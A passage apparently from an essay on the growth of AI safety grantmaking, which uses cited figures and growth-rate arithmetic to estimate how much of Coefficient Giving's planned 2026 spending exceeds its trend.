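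Earlier grants produced many of these applicants, since some graduates of training programmes such as MATS start or staff organizations that need money themselves, so the growth compounds. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all donors' AI safety giving at about $9 million in 2017, against more than $400 million from Coefficient Giving alone in 2025, an average rise of about 60% a year. At that rate, Coefficient Giving would have reached about $640 million in 2026 with no change in anyone's expectations. It plans to spend over $1 billion, so shorter timelines, expected donors and faster approvals together have to explain only the extra $360 million or so.
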